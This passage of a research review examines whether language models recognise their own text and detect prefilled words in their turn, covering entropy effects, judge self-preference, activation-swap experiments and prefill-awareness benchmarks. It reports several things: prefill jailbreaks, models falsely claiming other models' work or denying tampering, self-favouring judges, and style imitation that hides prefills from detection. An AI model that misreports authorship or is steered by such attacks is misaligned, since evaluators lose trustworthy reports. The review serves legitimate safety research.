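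The prefill for both requests was the first few words of Llama's own answer to the specific request, such as "Haggis is". Llama would have written these words anyway after the specific request, but after the open one it would usually have chosen a different food.

The paper's main text says that entropy was higher after the specific request, but the figure caption says it was higher after the open request in all eight pairs. The caption is probably right, because the heading, abstract and discussion all say that an unexpected prefill raises entropy.

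If so, the model became less certain after words it had written in answer to another question. The same model wrote the text in both cases, and only the text's fit with the request differed. The base model showed the reverse pattern, so the effect can't be due only to a specific request making any answer easier to predict. The result is based on only ten continuations per condition. When asked, Llama can also identify whether someone prefilled its answer, but it seems to use a different mechanism.

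### Does low entropy amount to recognition?

Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the gap as implicit recognition. This is reasonable in a weak sense, since anyone who measured the entropy could often work out which of the five models had written an answer. But recognition usually means that the reader identifies the text as its own, and a model can have low entropy without doing that. For example, it also has low entropy on a famous speech it has memorised but didn't write.

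Most of the results are what we would expect if the model's own text were simply easy for it to predict. The persona and prefill tests support this interpretation, because in both the model's predictions were less certain on text from its own network when that text didn't fit the instructions or the question.

To find evidence of an effect beyond surprise, researchers would need to compare a model's own text with another author's text that is equally surprising to the model, token by token. If entropy were still lower on the model's own text, surprise could not explain the remaining difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't report such a comparison, and they leave open how the model might distinguish its own text from another author's.

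A model's activations can distinguish its own writing from human writing even when the human writing is more predictable to the model. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), human summaries of news articles had lower perplexity for Ministral-3-8B than its own summaries did, perhaps because it had seen the articles in training. Using low perplexity to identify the model's own summaries therefore did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.32, while classifiers on its activations scored above 0.99. But the classifiers needed only a difference in style, which is easy to find, to separate the two sets of summaries, so the result doesn't show that Ministral recognized itself as the author.

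The evidence for the entropy gap is also narrow. The 20 questions are mostly simple requests for explanations, which most assistants answer in similar ways. The surprise measurements, the steering and the prefill tests all used Llama 3.1 70B or its base version. Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that the models they used were well behind the frontier. They did not test agents, whose context constantly mixes their own words with files, web pages and tool output.

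### Do judges prefer their own answers because they are predictable?

Low surprise may also affect how models judge quality. Researchers often use one model to grade answers from several models, including itself. Self-preference is the tendency of such a judge to rate its own answers too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

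Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that perplexity was responsible instead. They used pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and defined the bias as a difference between two rates of agreement with those people:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people do) − P(judge picks the other answer | people do)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, a bias of 0.52. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so a judge that was unsure about a pair could reasonably lean towards the kind of answer GPT-4 usually gives, even if it didn't favour its own writing.

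Wataoka and colleagues compared six open models' judgements with the perplexity of the answers they judged. Four of the models favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four favoured an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. Their self-preference could therefore be a preference for predictable text, which includes their own. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference bias, but the researchers couldn't test it this way because they had no access to its perplexities.

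Later results suggest that perplexity is at most part of the explanation:

- In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers in different languages, the difference in perplexity had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference. A correlation of that size accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation.
- *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have weakened a preference for familiar wording, but self-preference increased. The researchers suggest that the judge was favouring the answer whose content it agreed with.
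- Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared answers with similar perplexity and still found some self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues tested judges on medical conversations and on tasks whose requirements a program can check. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a requirement as met, then divided its rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. However, that quarter may cover a wide range of perplexities, and a judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable ones in it.

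The same judges also guessed whether they had written each answer. For their own programming answers, the ratio was 1.88 when they claimed authorship and 0.72 when they didn't. This seems to support recognition as the cause, but according to *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), models' claims of authorship rest partly on how good a text seems. A judge that wrongly believes a program works might pass it and claim it without recognising it as its own.

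It is also unclear how much self-preference there is to explain. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. The harmful cases were mostly questions that the judge had itself got wrong, where a judge may be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for guessing by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and asking the judge again. On a set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1% of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the other models' answers. Across all their experiments, the judge's uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. Some judges still showed a substantial bias, such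 as Gemma 2 9B, with a difference of 22.9 points on the general requests.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then graded their own and each other's choices on a seven-point scale. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet the judges did not favour their own selections after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. This is compatible with the perplexity explanation, because the models had written none of the sentences.

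The judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled as another language model's, and the effect was the same when the label was false.

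## Can a model tell when words were placed in its own turn?

Prefills are a useful test of whether a model can recognise its own words, because they carry the assistant's role marker even though someone else wrote them. To identify a prefill, a model must therefore rely on the words themselves or on how well they fit what came before.

A model has no record of which words it sampled, but later positions can attend to activations at earlier ones, and those activations may already contain a prediction of the answer. The model could therefore check whether the words in its turn match that prediction. Two experiments tested this by changing earlier activations without changing the words.

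### Making a planted word look intended

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models in four steps:

1. Ask the model which word it thinks of when it reads a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly."
2. Put a random word in the model's turn as its answer, such as "bread".
3. Ask whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.
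4. Run the same conversation again, but add a vector for "bread" to one layer's activations at the sentence's tokens.

Lindsey made the vector by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. With the vector added in the right layers, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word much less often. It also made up reasons for having used the word.

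Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with runs that had either no added vector or a vector for an unrelated word. The matching vector reduced apologies more than the unrelated one did, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the network. Adding the matching vector after the planted word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The concept therefore had to be present before the word appeared. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, but many other Claude models showed some effect.

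Lindsey concludes that the model checks its earlier "intentions", meaning its predictions of its own next words. An attention head might do this by comparing the word in the answer with the word that earlier activations predicted. But the vector might instead make the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" becomes a reasonable reply. The model would then be judging whether the word fits the sentence, without any record of what it was going to say. Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one.

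Even if Lindsey is right, the model can't detect who supplied the word, since its activations would be the same if it had sampled "bread" itself. It can only estimate how likely it was to choose that word, so it will be wrong about the source whenever it samples an unlikely word or someone else inserts a likely one.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives related evidence that models can use traces left at earlier positions. The researchers changed a model's stored activations to represent a concept, then stopped intervening before asking the model about it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such traces, the model reported the change in 39.9% of cases, with false alarms in 0.8%.

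### Swapping the stored question

For each token it processes, a language model stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine where to attend and takes information from the values. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored keys and values for a user's request to see whether this changed Llama 3.1 70B's judgement about a prefill.

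They used the same pairs of open and specific requests as in their entropy experiment, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the request, look for signs of a prefill and say whether there was one. The table shows the two versions of the test, with pizza as an example of a food the model might choose.

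| | Causing a false alarm | Hiding a real prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the text | "Think of a food" | "Think of a food" |
| Start of the answer | the model's own choice, such as pizza | "Haggis is", written in by the researchers |
| Normal verdict | not prefilled | prefilled |
| Replacement keys and values | from "Describe haggis" | from "Describe haggis" |
| Verdict after the swap | prefilled | not prefilled |

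The swap caused false alarms in all eight pairs, though the researchers had to try making it at different points. Swapping at the first word of the answer did so in only five. They tested the reverse on the five topics where the model reliably detected short prefills. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

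The swap could work even when it was made after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. This left the activations for the answer unchanged, so the model must have compared the answer with the stored request when it gave its verdict. In the entropy effect, by contrast, surprising words change the model's confidence as it reads them.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the directions that track surprisal and entropy carried the effect. At each layer, they calculated how the swap changed the output of attention, and split this change into two parts:

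change = part along the surprisal and entropy directions + everything else

Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect, so the information that changes the verdict lies outside those directions. This isn't surprising, since the swap mainly changes what the request is about. The researchers split only the output of attention, not what the rest of the network did with it, so later computations might still turn the mismatch into a signal of surprise.

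It is less clear that the stored states contain an intention. The swap replaces everything the model can retrieve about the request, including its wording. A request about haggis followed by an answer about pizza would be evidence of a prefill, whatever the model had planned to say. But such a mismatch can't explain why the model detected "Haggis is" before the swap, because haggis is a reasonable answer to "Think of a food". Lindsey's experiment avoids the problem by keeping the request the same, so together the two experiments make a better case than either does alone that the model compares the text with its earlier predictions.

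### How often models detect prefills

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well models do this without any change to their activations. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven different wordings and kept only those to which a model always gave the same answer, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then placed text in the model's turn in one of three ways:

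- the beginning of its reasoning, cut off in the middle of a sentence
- the first 25 or so words of its answer
- a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice

The researchers measured detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked later, answered that some of its text was not its own. Resistance means that its final answer went against the position in the prefill.

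When prefilled text argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of prefills placed in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, and 9% of those placed in an earlier turn. It raised no false alarms on untouched conversations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and its 100% accuracy on untouched conversations, was therefore about 68% for the first two placements and 55% for earlier turns. Many of the other models tested detected almost no prefills.

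Detection and resistance were barely correlated (0.08) across models and types of prefill. The table shows how often Opus did one without the other.

| Location of the prefill | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Resistance alone is poor evidence that a model has recognized a prefill. A model with a stable preference for indie games may return to that preference whether or not it has noticed anything odd about the text. On questions where Opus's preference was less consistent, it resisted prefills less often but detected them at about the same rate.

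### Style and preference

Opus wrote the prefills for the main test in separate conversations, where the researchers told it which side to argue for. The text was off-policy because the context was different, but it came from the same network. To measure the effect of style, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the prefills without changing their arguments.

The results are odds ratios, the factors by which a change multiplies the odds of an event, p/(1 − p). Rephrasing by another model multiplied the odds that Opus would detect a prefill by 4.73, which would raise a 20% chance to about 54%. Having the prefill argue against Opus's preference instead of for it multiplied those odds by only 1.74, but it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32.4. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance. Two other Claude models showed a similar pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended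 on the preference and not on which model had rephrased the text.

Imitating Opus's style made prefills much harder to detect. When Opus saw five of its own natural answers before writing the prefills, its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, and from 35% and 9% to zero for the other two types. An extreme change of style could make even a poor detector succeed. Gemma 3 27B detected 96% of prefills written in a cutesy internet dialect, but only 1% of those written in capital letters with many exclamation marks.

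Resistance and detection diverged further on questions with higher stakes. On 331 questions about ethics and dangerous goals, such as seeking power, Opus's resistance to prefilled reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting that reasoning fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When Opus objected explicitly, it criticised the question or called the prefilled position its own mistake. It almost never identified the position as someone else's text.

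### Stronger questioning

The main test probably underestimates what Opus can detect, because Opus had to answer immediately. With the strongest questioning, Opus detected 95% of the prefills in its reasoning. Letting it reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on these prefills to 96%. Its accuracy was lower when the question didn't mention prefill attacks.

However, the reasoning prefills had an unusual format. Anthropic's interface doesn't let users write into the model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a visible reasoning tag in the answer. When Opus explained why it suspected such a prefill, it cited the unusual structure, mostly this tag, in 97% of cases. But the tag may not be the real cue, since at least some of the untouched answers contained it too, and a model's explanation of its verdict may be wrong.

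Models whose reasoning is accessible did much worse. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers altered the models' reasoning in half of the examples and warned them that someone might have changed it. Accuracy was generally only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than chance.

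The models were also no better at finding changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. This suggests that they looked for general oddities rather than comparing the text with how they would have reasoned. A further test by Napa and colleagues supports this explanation. When told that someone had inserted one irrelevant step, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. When the change was a missing or paraphrased step, they located it in only a few percent.

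### Misleading clues in longer transcripts

Detection is harder to measure in realistic transcripts because texts by different authors can differ in many ways besides authorship. Wang and colleagues found three problems when they asked models about the work of AI agents.

One was hidden formatting. Software used to replay the transcripts had added coded tags to messages by GPT-5.2. The software's normal view didn't show the tags, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. Removing the tags lowered Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts, apparently the share it disowned, from 34% to 10%, but raised the rate slightly on programming tasks.

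Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed to remember the whole thought process behind a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. This bias would have looked like excellent detection if the test had included only other models' transcripts.

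The test most relevant to safety lacks that comparison. The researchers showed models 500 artificial transcripts in which an agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and Opus 4.5 classified 88% of them as not its own. But models rarely behave this way naturally, so the researchers had no genuine examples for measuring false alarms, and Opus might reject any transcript of serious misconduct, including one it had written.

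Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same conversations with one assistant message replaced. Opus 4.6 identified the replaced messages best, with an AUROC of 0.80. This test controls for the differences between tasks, but the tested model generally hadn't written the original messages either. The test therefore measures whether a model can find the message that doesn't match the others, which it could do without recognising its own writing. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

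### Claiming harmful answers

Prefills are also a common way to attack models. An attacker starts the answer to a harmful request with a few cooperative words, and the model often continues from there. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tried this on ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They then asked each model Lindsey's question, whether it had meant to say that. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still labeled an average of 25.3% of the answers as intended.

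A low rate of claiming is not enough to show recognition, since a model might disown everything. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract the rate for prefilled answers from the rate for normal ones:

recognition gap = P(claim | normal answer) − P(claim | prefilled answer)

Qwen3-14B labeled about 87% of its normal answers and 12.7% of the prefilled ones as its own. This gap of 74 percentage points was the largest of any model's. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small gaps or labeled prefilled answers as their own more often than normal ones.

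The gap seems to reflect disapproval of the content more than a memory of what the model intended. The models mostly explained their denials by citing safety or their duty to refuse. When the researchers edited the models' weights to remove a direction associated with refusing requests, the gap fell almost to zero. Removing a random direction often reduced the gap too, so the refusal direction may not be the only one involved.

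The models' answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three larger Qwen models almost always denied it, for both normal and prefilled answers. Training the models to answer the question about intention could improve their accuracy on that question, but it did not improve their accuracy on the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more vulnerable to the attack.

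The attacker writes only the beginning of these answers, and the model generates the rest. A model that claims to have written the whole answer is therefore clearly wrong only about the beginning.

### Reactions to altered answers

People who use prefills don't usually ask the model whether it noticed anything, so its unprompted reactions matter too. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) studied these reactions in 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. As a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model answered 100 questions with 101 different replacements, and three of the 19 models also judged all the replies.

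In all 19 models, the words after a replacement had higher average surprisal than the normal answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token. Between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on an odd word, and between 62% and 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced.

Larger disturbances did not reliably lead to more comments. Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which commented in 13% of replies, and only a third as much in Qwen2.5-14B, which commented in 46%. The rise isn't evidence that a model recognised interference, because text after a misplaced word is hard to predict whatever put the word there.

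When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B began its answer with "Canoeberra" after the program inserted "canoe", then corrected it to "Canberra". Other models explained the inserted words as a typing error, a mistake in the user's question or their own attempt to be playful. In ordinary text, all of these cause strange words more often than a program secretly editing the answer does, so the models may simply have predicted the most plausible explanation. The program also kept making replacements while the models wrote their explanations, which made a correct one harder to write.

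### What prefills can show about natural behaviour

Researchers use prefills to put a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself. For example, they can write the start of a harmful plan in the model's turn to see whether the model continues it. These experiments show how a model behaves after someone else's words, which may differ from how it would behave after its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that an unexpected prefill makes a model's next predictions less certain, and they warn that even a prefill of good reasoning leaves the model in an unfamiliar state.

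A prefilled test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model that would continue a harmful plan of its own might abandon one that doesn't sound like its own writing. A model might also continue a plan it would never have started, because the prefill makes continuing the most likely response. In Wang and colleagues' test with transcripts of misconduct, GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the behaviour in about 94% of cases. The result alone doesn't show whether it was well behaved, detected the prefill or recognised that it was being tested.

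Models rarely mention a prefill unprompted and often resist one without detecting it, so checking for mentions is not enough. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection and resistance separately. Researchers can also include untouched transcripts of the same kind and check the exact text the model receives for hidden tags. Prefills that imitate the model's natural style reduce detection more than they reduce resistance, so style alone can't make a prefill equivalent to something the model would have written.

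The safest comparison is with cases where the model reached the same situation by itself, even if such cases are rare and take many attempts to find. This also applies to studies of activations, because a probe that detects a harmful plan after a prefill may be responding partly to the mismatch between the plan and what the model would have written. That mismatch would be smaller or absent if the model had written the plan itself.
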